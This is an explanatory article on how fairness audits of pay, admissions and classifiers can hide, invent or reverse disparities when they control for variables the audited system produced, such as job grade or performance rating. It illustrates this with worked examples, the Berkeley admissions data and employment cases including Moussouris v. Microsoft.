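# Fairness audits that control for variables the audited system helped produce

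## What does it mean to control for something the audited system produced?

A fairness audit examines how a decision process treats groups of people, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. The process might set pay, admit students, approve loans or choose whom the police search. Auditors usually begin with a gap in results, and people often object that the groups differ in other ways too. For example, they may say that the men at a firm earn more because they hold more senior jobs. Auditors usually control for such a difference by comparing only people who are alike in that respect. This works well enough when the difference arose outside the process, but it can be badly misleading when the process itself produced the difference.

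Suppose an employer's managers give each employee a grade from 1 to 5, and the payroll office sets pay by grade alone. An auditor who suspects that the employer underpays women compares men with women within each grade and finds no gap. The audit could not have found one, because everyone in a grade is paid the same. It would show no gap whether the managers graded accurately or placed every woman a grade too low.

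The *audited system* is the whole decision process under examination, including the managers, the payroll office and any software they use. Grade is a *system-generated variable*, one that the audited system assigned or influenced. The *raw disparity* is the difference in average pay between men and women before any adjustment. The *adjusted disparity* is the difference that remains once the auditor *controls for* (or *conditions on*) chosen variables by comparing only people who have the same values of those variables.

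Auditors control for a variable such as job grade in two main ways. One is to find the pay gap D(g) within each grade g and average the gaps using chosen weights w(g), so the adjusted disparity is the sum of w(g) × D(g). The other is to fit a regression such as pay = a + b × male + c(g), where "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman and c(g) is a separate constant for each grade. The adjusted disparity is then b, which is also a weighted average of the within-grade gaps, but the regression sets the weights. A grade with m men and f women is weighted in proportion to m × f / (m + f), so grades with many men and many women count most. Traag and Waltman (2022) point out in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* that restricting a study to certain people, such as those the police have arrested, is also conditioning, even if no control variable appears in an equation.

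### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether controlling for a variable helps depends on what causes it and what it affects. Statisticians draw these relationships as a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Three small graphs cover most of what follows.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two other variables. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, imagine hiring software suspected of favouring conservatives. A candidate's socio-economic status affects both political belief and the chance of selection, because richer candidates have had better schooling and training. Conservatives would then get more of the jobs even if the software took no account of politics. Comparing candidates of the same status removes the false association, and people have this kind of case in mind when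 they call controlling for variables good practice.

A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. If sex affects job grade and grade affects pay, then grade is a mediator of sex's effect on pay. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, class a mediator as a "bad control" when the analyst wants to measure the whole effect, because controlling for it blocks part of that effect. They extend the warning to variables that the mediator affects. If senior grades come with larger offices, an auditor who controls for office size has partly controlled for grade.

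A *collider* is a variable with two or more causes, and conditioning on it can make those causes look related even when they are not. Binkyte and colleagues suppose that the data about the hiring software came mainly from labour-union records, and that liberals and people who were hired are both more likely to join a union. A liberal may therefore be in the records because of politics alone, whereas a conservative is more likely to be there because they were hired. Anyone who studies only these records will see conservatives hired at a higher rate, and could see this even if the employer ignored politics.

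An audit by sex has few true confounders to control for, because little in a personnel file could have caused an employee's sex. Most of the available controls are variables that come later, and these can create problems of their own. Suppose that sex affects an employee's grade, and that skill, which nobody recorded, raises both grade and bonuses within the grade. Grade is then a mediator between sex and pay, and also a collider, because sex and skill both affect it. Controlling for grade removes the effect of sex that runs through grade, but it also creates an association between sex and skill that can bias the estimate. If the auditor leaves grade out, the estimate includes the mediated effect. Traag and Waltman observe that in graphs with this shape, when a variable like skill is unrecorded, there is no straightforward way to isolate the direct effect of sex on pay. They therefore criticize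 the practice of adding every available control and trusting whatever gap remains.

### The Berkeley admissions data

Adjustment can still be legitimate, and in the best-known example in the field it was a clear improvement on not adjusting. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analysed 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If both sexes had had the same chance of admission, 277 more women would have got in.

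Faculty in each department largely decided whom to admit, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the large shortfall. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four showed a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined deficit of 26 women. Six showed one against men, with a combined deficit of 64. The shortfall arose because men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English and 2% of those in mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues then recalculated the expected number of women admitted by multiplying each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there and adding up the results. This gave about 1,433 women. Berkeley had admitted 1,493, 60 more than expected.

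The statisticians Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which took over a third of all applicants:

| Department | Share of male applicants admitted | Share of female applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
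| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

The raw disparity is 15 percentage points in favour of men. Freedman and colleagues adjust it by weighting each department by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes, and get 39% for men and 43% for women, a gap of four points in favour of women. Nearly all of that gap comes from department A, where only 108 women applied; the other five departments roughly cancel out. A regression would give department A less weight, which reduces the advantage to women to a little under two points. Two honest auditors can therefore report different adjusted disparities from the same table.

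The adjustment also depended on the assumption that men and women applying to the same discipline were equally well qualified, which Bickel and colleagues said they could not test. If the few women who applied to engineering in 1973 were on average stronger candidates than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination.

Still, comparing within departments was the right way to test whether the people deciding on applications had favoured men, because those people did not choose where anyone applied. If applicants had instead applied to Berkeley as a whole, and a central office had assigned most of the women to the crowded departments, the table and the adjusted figures of 39% and 43% could have been exactly the same. But the adjustment would then have removed the effect of the decision that kept the women out. Because the data can't distinguish these two cases, the auditor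 has to know how each applicant's department was determined. In the employer's case, managers determined the grades.

### Who produced the variable

It helps to sort the variables that lie between group membership and the final outcome by whether the person, an earlier institution, or the audited system produced them.

A Berkeley applicant's choice of department was mostly, but not wholly, the applicant's own. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. They singled out mathematics, which many women had not been prepared for and which the departments that were easier to enter tended to require. On that account, schools were partly responsible for the choice. If some departments had a reputation for treating women badly, and women stayed away for that reason, then the university under audit was partly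 responsible too, because those women were responding to its past conduct.

School diplomas are a clearer example of a variable produced by an earlier institution. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma for better-paid jobs. Schools had issued or withheld the diplomas, but the company decided that they should count, and the US Supreme Court held that business needs did not justify this. An auditor who controlled for the diploma would have adjusted away the effect of the requirement that the court struck down.

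The audited system can produce several kinds of variables, including the employer's grades and ratings. Meredith Somers, writing for MIT Sloan, describes research by Li, Benson and Shue on 30,000 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Women there received higher performance ratings than men but 8.3% lower ratings for "potential", and they were 14% less likely to be promoted. An auditor who compared only men and women with equal potential ratings would miss whatever part of the promotion gap results from those ratings, which is the part most worth examining.

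*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) describes a hypothetical clinic where nurse practitioners score each patient's risk as low, medium or high, and a physician then decides whom to screen for cancer. The nurses give Black patients lower scores than similar white patients. The physician screens white patients who score medium or high, but Black patients only when they score high. Comparing patients within the same risk tier reveals the physician's double standard, because medium-risk white patients are screened and medium-risk Black patients are not, but it misses the bias in the nurses' scores. If the physician used the same threshold for everyone, the gap within each tier would disappear, but the nurses' low scores would still keep some Black patients from being screened.

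Auditors most easily overlook presence in the records, because it never appears as a column in the data. A study of how the police treat the people they arrest can include only people the police decided to arrest, so every comparison it makes is already conditional on a decision made by the system under study.

Whether the audited system produced a variable also depends on where the auditor draws the boundary of the system. The nurse's score is the system's own product in an audit of the whole clinic, but an earlier party's work in an audit of the physician alone.

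### What the auditor wants to know

Bohren and colleagues use a version of the same clinic to show how much the boundary matters. Three economists study whether race affects screening. The first gives the physician identical files for Black and white patients and finds that the physician recommends screening somewhat less often for white patients. The second gives patients of both races the same medical history to report but lets the nurses write it up, and finds that the physician recommends screening slightly more often for white patients, because the nurses describe their histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same true cancer status and finds that the physician recommends screening much more often for white patients, largely because Black patients less often know their family's history of the disease. All three measured correctly, but they answered different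 questions because they held different things fixed.

For the employer, one such question is whether the last step, the payroll office, pays a man and a woman of the same grade the same. Grade is the correct control here because the payroll office acts on it. Traditional audit studies make the same kind of comparison. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) explains that researchers present employers with job applicants who are identical except for perceived race or gender to try to detect *disparate treatment*, the US legal term for treating people differently because of group membership. It also notes that some audits of algorithms aim instead to document that a process produces disparities.

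An auditor can also ask whether the whole system gives equal treatment to people who were alike when they entered it. The auditor should then control for what employees had when they joined, such as earlier experience, but not for grade, because grading is part of the system being audited. The answer also matters for choosing a remedy, since Traag and Waltman point out that intervening at the wrong link does nothing to correct the bias. If the bias lies in how managers assign grades, rewriting the pay scale to guarantee equal pay within each grade will not improve women's position.

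The auditor may instead accept that the results are unequal and ask whether the inequality is justified. Statistics can partly answer this by comparing people who are alike in the factors the decision should depend on. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposes one such test, which can check, for example, whether a bank approves Black and white applicants at similar rates when their risk of default is similar. Traag and Waltman hold that data cannot determine which factors a decision should depend on, because whether an effect is justified is an ethical question.

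Suppose the employer's managers award higher grades for unbroken service and apply this rule to everyone, but more women than men have taken time away to raise children. The payroll office pays everyone in the same grade equally, and managers give the same grade to people with the same service, yet women still earn less. Anyone defending the rule would have to show that unbroken service leads to better work, so the auditor needs to compare people whose work is equally good. The obvious measure of good work is the performance rating, but the same managers also write those ratings.

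## How can a control hide, invent or reverse a disparity?

Suppose for now that an outsider can see how well each employee works without relying on the managers' ratings. A firm employs 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are high performers. Grade 1 pays $50,000, grade 2 pays $80,000, and high performers in either grade get $5,000 more. The managers keep all the low performers in grade 1. They promote all 500 high-performing men to grade 2, but only 300 of the 500 high-performing women.

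| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 2, high performers | 500 at $85,000 | 300 at $85,000 |
| Grade 1, high performers | none | 200 at $55,000 |
| Grade 1, low performers | 500 at $50,000 | 500 at $50,000 |
| Average pay in grade 2 | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| Average pay in grade 1 | $50,000 | about $51,430 |
| Average pay overall | $67,500 | $61,500 |

The raw disparity is $6,000 in favour of men, and all of it comes from the 200 women whom the managers failed to promote. Each of them loses $30,000 a year, which adds up to $6 million, or an average of $6,000 for each woman at the firm.

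An auditor who controls for grade gets a very different answer. Men and women in grade 2 earn the same, and women in grade 1 earn about $1,430 more than men. A regression of pay on sex and grade combines these gaps into an adjusted disparity of about $870 in favour of women. The firm could truthfully say that it pays women slightly more than men in the same grade.

The women's lead in grade 1 exists only because the managers held good women back. Of the 700 women in that grade, 200 are high performers with a bonus, and none of the 500 men are. If the managers had treated women worse by promoting only 100 of them, the raw disparity would double to $12,000, but the adjusted figure would look better for women, with their lead in grade 1 growing to about $2,220.

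If the firm drops the $5,000 bonus, everyone in a grade earns the same, so the within-grade gap is zero. Men now average $65,000 and women $59,000, so the raw disparity is still $6,000.

Comparing men and women with the same performance, without controlling for grade, would reveal the disparity. With the bonus in place, high-performing men earn $12,000 more than high-performing women, while low-performing men and women earn the same. Controlling for both performance and grade would make the gap disappear again. It would also exclude the 200 unpromoted women from any matched comparison, because the firm has no high-performing men in grade 1 to match them with.

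### The general case

The same thing happens with many grades and with managers who make honest mistakes. Let G be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let Q be the quality of a person's work, which the auditor has not recorded. Quality has a variance of 1 and is independent of G, so women and men are equally good on average. The managers assign a grade M:

M = −cG + Q + e

Here c is the amount by which they mark women down, and e is random error with variance s, unrelated to sex or quality. The payroll office then sets pay Y, in thousands of dollars:

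Y = aG + bM + dQ + noise

The number a is how much more a woman is paid than a man of the same grade and quality, and it is negative if she is paid less. The extra pay for each grade point is b, and the extra pay for quality within a grade is d.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (a − bc)G + (b + d)Q + be + noise. Quality and error are unrelated to sex, so the total effect of sex on pay, which is the difference between women's and men's average pay, is a − bc.

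To find what happens when the auditor controls for grade, ask what a grade reveals about quality. Rearranging the first equation gives M + cG = Q + e. Quality contributes 1 of the 1 + s units of variance in that sum, so the best linear estimate of Q is (M + cG)/(1 + s). A woman is therefore better than a man with the same grade by c/(1 + s) on average, because she reached it despite the markdown. Substituting this estimate for Q in the pay equation gives

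Y = [a + dc/(1 + s)]G + [b + d/(1 + s)]M + remainder

The remainder is unrelated to sex or grade, so the grade-adjusted coefficient on sex is **a + dc/(1 + s)**.

The adjusted coefficient exceeds the total effect by bc + dc/(1 + s). The bc term appears because grade is a mediator, and controlling for it removes from the coefficient the pay that women lose through low grades. The dc/(1 + s) term appears because grade is also a collider of sex and quality. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) makes a similar split for linear models in general, and calls the part that does not come from blocking a mediator "unintended" bias.

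The next few examples put numbers into the two formulas. In all of them, the managers mark women down by c = 0.5 and the error variance is s = 1.

| What the control does | a | b | d | Total effect | Grade-adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a disparity | 0 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Reverses it | 0 | 10 | 4 | −5 | +1 |
| Invents one | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Hides unequal pay within grades as well | −1 | 10 | 4 | −6 | 0 |

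In the row where the control invents a disparity, grade has no effect on pay, perhaps because it is only a job title. Women and men earn the same on average, but the regression shows women earning $1,000 more. If the managers had instead marked women up by 0.5, it would have shown women earning $1,000 less, and the firm would have been accused of underpaying them.

In the last row, the payroll office pays a woman $1,000 less than an equally good man in the same grade. The adjusted disparity is still zero because the women in each grade are better workers, and their extra pay for quality exactly offsets the penalty. So even an auditor who cares only about the payroll office cannot conclude from an adjusted disparity of zero that the office is fair.

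More accurate grading increases the collider part of the error. With s = 9, a grade is mostly noise, and the reversed coefficient shrinks from +1 to +0.2. With s = 0, the grade differs from quality only by the markdown, and the coefficient rises to +2.

The economist Scott Cunningham simulated a similar labour market of 10,000 workers in the textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs*. Discrimination lowered women's wages by 1 directly and by another 2 by pushing women into worse occupations. The raw coefficient on being female was −3.07. Controlling for occupation changed it to +0.60, and also controlling for ability, which an auditor would not normally have data on, changed it to −0.99. The two formulas predict −3 and +0.6 for the first two coefficients.

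### More data and better data

Neither formula contains the number of employees, so if an auditor of the firm with the reversed disparity collected a hundred times as many records, the estimate would still be about +1. Its standard error would be about ten times smaller, which would make the misleading estimate look more certain.

The error comes from not knowing quality, so recording it would help. A regression of pay on sex, grade and quality gives a, the payroll office's own treatment of women. A regression on sex and quality without grade gives a − bc, the effect of the whole process.

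In practice the auditor would have a performance rating rather than quality itself. Suppose the rating equals quality plus independent random error with a variance of 1. Adding it to the regression for the firm with the reversed disparity reduces the coefficient from +1 to about +0.67, when the true direct effect is zero. If the raters also mark women down by 0.5, the coefficient instead rises to about +1.33, so adding a second biased control can make the error from the first one worse.

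### Post-treatment bias and "bad controls"

Statisticians call the cause under study the "treatment", which in the pay example is the employee's sex. *Post-treatment bias* is the error that comes from conditioning on something the treatment has affected, such as grade. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the rule of thumb against doing so to William Cochran in 1957 and Paul Rosenbaum in 1984.

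Ding explains the rule with an argument that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin published in 2002. Each person has two possible values of the later variable, one with the treatment and one without. If a drug saves weak patients, the survivors who took it will include people who would have died without it, so the treated and untreated survivors are different kinds of patients. Similarly, some of the women in grade 1 would be in grade 2 if the managers had judged them as men.

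Rosenbaum's own position was less absolute than the rule of thumb. The blogger state0610 (2015) quotes a passage from his 1984 article, about studies without randomized treatment, in which he wrote that adjusting for a variable measured after treatment and not adjusting for it can both give biased estimates, for different reasons. Adjusting may be advisable when that variable is a plausible stand-in for an earlier one that nobody measured. For example, a study of high schools might use sophomore test scores if it has none from before high school. Adjusting may also be advisable when the groups differ greatly in something the treatment should hardly have affected. In both cases, Rosenbaum thought it would usually be necessary to test the conclusion against a range of assumptions about how the treatment affected the variable.

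An employer could make the stand-in argument for grade, and pay data alone can't refute it. Suppose the firm with the reversed disparity is Firm A. Its women are as good as its men, but its managers mark women down by 0.5, and its payroll office ignores sex. At Firm B, women's average quality on arrival is 0.5 lower than men's, perhaps because their schools served them badly. Firm B's managers mark nobody down, and its payroll office adds $2,000 to every woman's pay. The firms are otherwise identical.

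The two firms would have identical records of sex, grade and pay, with women earning $5,000 less than men overall and $1,000 more within grades. Yet Firm A pays women $5,000 less than equally good men, and Firm B pays them $2,000 more. To tell the firms apart, an auditor would need evidence about how good the women were when they arrived, or about how the managers grade.

Econometricians call this the problem of "bad controls". Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in the journal version of *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, credit Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke with a typical account, in which a bad control is itself an outcome of the cause under study and a good control is a variable whose value was already fixed when that cause took effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of estimating the effect of education on wages from employed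 people alone, which conditions on employment, a variable that education affects.

Cinelli and colleagues object that timing is neither necessary nor sufficient for telling good controls from bad ones. If sex affects the size of an employee's uniform, and uniform size has nothing else to do with pay, then controlling for it makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A variable that comes before the treatment can also be a bad control if it is a collider, meaning that it is affected by both an unmeasured cause of the treatment and an unmeasured cause of the outcome. The timing rule is still a good warning for fairness audits, because a grade or rating almost always depends on some quality that also affects the outcome.

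They also describe a reversal in real data. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. A plausible explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby is that small, something else is the cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and these can be more dangerous than smoking. Birth weight here corresponds to grade, and the other causes of low weight correspond to unrecorded quality.

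### An experiment with a known answer

The size of this error is hard to show in real data because the right answer is usually unknown, but a randomized experiment can provide it. For *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) asked Americans how likely they would be to vote to keep Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court justice, in office. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Among the 1,182 people who answered, reading this lowered support by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

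Montgomery and colleagues then controlled for how far each person's politics seemed to be from Eid's, which they had measured after people read about Trump. The estimated effect shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. Among people who saw themselves as close to Eid, the estimate was +0.257, as if Trump's approval had increased support for Eid. The news had made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to Eid after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close without it, and comparing these two groups undid the randomization.

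Conditioning on a variable that the treatment affected can produce bias of any size or direction, whatever the sample size or estimation method. The mistake is common even among researchers who run experiments, who have good reason to avoid it. Of 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 conditioned on something that the treatment might have affected. In nine of those 35, the article's own results showed that the treatment had affected it.

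Experiments that test for discrimination can go wrong in the same way, as can analyses of police records. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials to ask about voting rules. The officials answered 70.5% of the emails signed with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those signed with Latino names. That comparison is sound because the researchers assigned the names. They also compared how friendly the replies were, but they could do this only for officials who replied. If the least friendly officials answered only the white names, the replies to Latino names would come from a friendlier set of officials, and could seem just as friendly even if each official was less friendly to Latino senders.

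### Audits of classifiers

Testing software with invented people can also hide a disparity. The usual test submits pairs of records that differ only in race or sex and checks whether the output changes. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a disparity this test misses. A company's classifier predicts salary from race, education and suburb. Three white people and three Black people have the same education. Two of the white people and one of the Black people live in suburb A, and the rest live in suburb B. The classifier predicts more than $50,000 for everyone in A and for nobody in B. Changing a person's race alone never changes the prediction, so the classifier passes the test, although it predicts the higher salary for two-thirds of the white people and one-third of the Black people.

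Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to collider bias, because they assume that race and actual salary both affect where people live. But the classifier uses suburb to make its prediction, so suburb is also a mediator between race and the prediction, as grade is between sex and pay. The test misses the disparity because it holds suburb fixed.

Their remedy is to control only for the causes of salary and to average the classifier's predictions over variables such as suburb. They tested it on a standard income dataset with an artificial suburb variable added. When they audited a decision tree using 1% of the records, their method found 72% of the cases of discrimination, compared with 56% for the paired test, and 99% of its flags were correct, compared with 80%. For a neural network, it found barely more cases than the paired test, 69% compared with 68%, but far fewer of its flags were wrong.

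The formula that Xu and colleagues give averages across suburbs, weighting each by its share of the whole population. For the six people, this gives both races a one-in-two chance of the higher prediction, which hides the disparity. Weighting each suburb by the share of each race that lives there restores the chances of two-thirds and one-third.

Their method also keeps every direct cause of the outcome as a control. Grade is a direct cause of pay, so the method would compare men and women within grades unless a regulator had ruled that grade was a proxy for sex. That comparison would find nothing wrong at the two-grade firm without the bonus.

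*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (2026) offers a partial safeguard called CONDOR, a method that tests a ranking with and without controls for task-relevant features. If group membership is related to the ranking only without the controls, the method classifies the influence as indirect. At the two-grade firm without the bonus, this would correctly direct the auditor to the grades. But if the relationship remains with the controls, the method treats it as direct discrimination. The auditor would then wrongly blame Firm A's payroll office, which ignores sex, because the relationship remains there only as a result of women being better workers than the men in each grade.

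## What happened when pay and admissions analyses controlled for grade or rating?

US courts have heard disputes over controls like grade and rating since the 1970s, mostly in cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by race, sex and other traits. Usually, the employees' expert fits a regression and reports a pay gap, and the gap shrinks when the employer's expert adds job grade or a performance rating. The employees reply that the employer's own bias produced the grade or rating. Lawyers call a control open to this objection a *tainted variable*.

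### Academic rank and supervisors' ratings

In *James v. Stockham Valves* (1977), a company accused of race discrimination argued that skill level, rather than race, determined its workers' jobs and wages. Rubinfeld notes in *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, a chapter for judges and lawyers, that the appeals court rejected this argument as circular. The court also warned that if white supervisors' evaluations were biased, a regression that controlled for those evaluations would incorporate that bias.

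Academic rank posed the same problem in university pay analyses. Full professors earn more than assistant professors, so a salary regression without rank compares people in different positions. But the university decides who becomes a full professor. In *Ottaviani v. State University of NY at New Paltz* (1988), women on the faculty alleged discrimination in salary, rank, and initial placement in rank. The trial court therefore had to examine how the university assigned ranks before deciding whether the regression should control for them. It held that the university had shown no discrimination in initial placement or promotion, so rank was a proper control.

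Testing placement for bias before analyzing salaries is sensible, but it makes the salary result depend on how good the first test was. A university promotes few people in any year, so that test can easily miss a bias that matters for pay.

*Coser v. L Moore* (1984) was a case against another New York state university. The appeals court accepted prior experience, prior academic rank and prior tenure as job-related criteria, and concluded that the trial judge's findings ruled out "gender-tainted criteria". A rank someone held before being hired is easier to defend as a control, because the university being examined did not award it.

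Judges disagreed more sharply about performance ratings. In 1988 Virginia Commonwealth University studied its professors' pay with a regression that controlled for doctoral degree, rank, tenure status and experience, among other things, but not for performance. It concluded that women were underpaid and gave them raises. Several male professors, who wanted the analysis to control for performance too, sued. The appeals court sent *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* back for trial in 1996. In Rubinfeld's account of the opinions, the main opinion suggested that whether performance belonged in the regression was a question of fact, one judge thought that a regression without it was too incomplete to admit as evidence, and a dissenting judge thought that the university had been right to leave it out.

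The formal legal rules are fairly favorable to employees whose expert leaves a variable out of a regression. The Supreme Court held in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) that an omission normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), an appeals court added that an employer who objects to a missing variable must show that including it would weaken the evidence of a disparity.

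In practice, courts may be harsher on employees' regressions. *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases* analysed 78 Title VII cases and found that employees were less likely to win at trial if the other side raised standard criticisms of their regression, such as omitted variables or sample size, even when the criticisms were spurious.

Before accepting that a control such as grade or rating is tainted, courts mainly want evidence about how the employer assigned it. The possibility of bias is rarely enough, since employers influence almost everything in a personnel file. It also matters whether the employees are challenging the assignment itself or only the pay that followed, and whether the control captures information about the work that the other variables miss.

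### Moussouris v. Microsoft

The fullest recent example is a suit that Katherine Moussouris, a former Microsoft employee, filed in 2015. She and two other women sought to represent women in technical jobs in Microsoft's pay bands, or "stock levels", 59 to 67. They alleged the company discriminated in performance evaluations, pay and promotions. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described the statistical evidence in *Moussouris v. Microsoft Corp.* (2018), its ruling on which experts it would hear.

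The women's expert, the Princeton economist Henry Farber, used company records from January 2010 to May 2016. He began with the gap between men and women and then added controls:

| Controls in the regression | How much less women earned |
|---|---|
| Before the controls below | 8.6% |
| Experience, age, year and location | 7.4% |
| The same, plus performance review and "discipline" (a family of related jobs) | 6.3% |
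| The same, plus job title | 2.8% |

Adding job title to the other controls cut the pay gap from 6.3% to 2.8%, which was still far too large to be due to chance. The size of the estimate therefore depended heavily on whether job title should be a control. Farber thought that 2.8% might understate the true gap, because Microsoft placed women in lower positions than comparable men. He called job title a tainted variable, along with stock level and a related grade called career stage.

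To support this, he tested the levels separately, using an *ordered probit*, a regression for outcomes that come in ranked categories. The model supposes that each employee has an unobserved score

L = βF + γX + e

where F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, X stands for the other characteristics in the model, and e is random. A series of cut-off points divides the scores into levels, so an employee whose score falls between the fifth and sixth cut-offs is in the sixth level. If β is negative, women are less likely than men with the same X to hold the higher levels. Farber's estimate of β was negative and statistically significant.

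He also found that women were 2.1 percentage points less likely than men to advance to the next stock level and 2.6 points less likely to advance to the next career stage. He calculated that women in stock levels 60 to 64 had received 518 fewer promotions than expected.

These tests are much better than asserting that the levels were biased, but they can't prove bias. As with any regression, if men and women differed in some unrecorded way that affected which level they deserved, the ordered probit's β would pick up that difference as well as any bias.

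Farber was also less strict with performance reviews than with job titles. The women had alleged bias in the reviews too, but he controlled for the reviews when he calculated the 6.3% figure. By his own reasoning about tainted variables, that figure might also be too low.

Microsoft asked the court to exclude Farber's analysis because he had left stock level out of the pay regression. Judge James Robart refused. Farber had explained that stock level is a pay band, so controlling for it comes close to comparing women with men who earn the same. He had also given reasons to think that bias affected the levels. Robart accepted these as sound reasons for leaving a variable out. He did not find that the levels were biased, because at that stage he was judging Farber's method, not his conclusions.

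In its brief against the class action, Microsoft (2018) argued that without a control for stock level, Farber could compare an entry-level woman at level 59 with an experienced man at level 65. The example is a little unfair, because Farber did control for age and experience, but the underlying point is reasonable. People at levels 59 and 65 usually do different work, and a regression that omits level treats pay differences due to level as unexplained unless its other controls account for them.

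The company also argued that the pay gap and the promotion gap were the same thing. Farber had largely conceded this when questioned, saying that pay and stock level "amount to the same statement". He had also acknowledged that his analysis did not show what women would earn if Microsoft promoted them at the same rate as men. So it would be wrong to add the two gaps together as separate injuries. But controlling for level would still hide any pay that women lost because they were wrongly denied promotions.

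Microsoft then broke the figures down by supervisor. Farber had found that, after his controls, more than 99% of women's working time was under top-level supervisors whose female staff earned less on average than their male staff. Microsoft's expert, Ali Saad, counted only supervisors with a statistically significant gap and found few. When he added stock level as a control, five of the second-tier supervisors, or 10%, had a significant pay gap in 2015. Both findings can be true, because a modest company-wide gap will often be too small to detect among one supervisor's staff. Microsoft replied that many of its groups contained 300 people or more.

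In his own study of promotions, Saad sorted employees into pools of people who were alike in everything recorded except sex, and compared promotions within each pool. In engineering this produced nearly 59,000 pools, 39% of which held a single person. The matching was so fine that almost 70% of the pools added nothing to the comparison, because almost 60% contained no women and another 8% contained only women. Even so, he found a statistically significant 2.21% shortfall in promotions for women in engineering. In IT operations he found a small surplus for women that could have been chance.

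None of this decided the case. Robart declined to certify a class in June 2018, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Katherine Moussouris v. Microsoft Corp* (2019). A class action needs a question with the same answer for all its members. The proposed class had more than 8,600 women in more than 8,000 different positions, and individual managers had broad discretion over pay and promotions. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the women had to identify a common way that managers across the company used that discretion, and the Ninth Circuit held that they had not.

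Black, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, reports the women's argument that Microsoft let managers recommend raises only within set ranges, and that an employee's range depended on past promotions. If they are right, a company rule made each missed promotion affect later pay.

The court's second objection applied to the claim of intentional discrimination. The proposed class included 2,126 women who had been managers at some point, and Moussouris herself had evaluated three of its members. The judges saw a conflict of interest between women who had written the disputed evaluations and women who had only received them. The plaintiffs dropped the case in November 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and no court ever ruled on whether Microsoft's levels were biased.

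### Google's 2018 pay review

Google's annual pay review takes the company's own levels as given. According to Google's *Ensuring we pay fairly and equitably*, the company first models each employee's pay from inputs such as the market rate for the job, location, level and performance rating. Managers can then adjust the amount if they give a reason. The review compares employees with the same job, level, location and performance, and Google raises pay wherever it finds a statistically significant discrepancy.

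Such a review can reveal little wrong with the modelled pay because it controls for much the same variables the model used. It is better suited to finding gaps in the discretionary adjustments. In 2018, Google's review found that managers had given men less discretionary money than women among Level 4 software engineers, a particularly large group, and Google raised the men's pay.

Google's pay adjustments were modest, although headlines presented it as a company that underpaid men. Its review covered 91% of employees and led to $9.7 million in adjustments for 10,677 people, or about $900 each. Almost half the money corrected offers to new employees, which Google had checked for the first time that year. The company did not say how much of the money went to men.

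Critics asked how employees had reached Level 4. Kelly Ellis, a former engineer who was suing Google over pay, had four years' experience when she joined in 2010 at Level 3. According to her lawsuit, that was the level for new graduates, and Google soon hired a man with similar experience at Level 4. The Bend Bulletin's *Google discovers that company wage gap favors women* reported critics' view that the pay adjustments fell far short of what a woman would have earned if Google had initially put her in the right grade. MPR News' *Google pay study finds it underpaid men for some jobs* quotes James Finberg, a lawyer for the women, as saying that the review contradicted expert analysis of Google's own payroll data.

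Google accepted part of this criticism in the same announcement. It said that equal pay within a level was "only part of the story". It said it would also examine levelling, performance ratings and promotion, starting with the levels it gave new hires.

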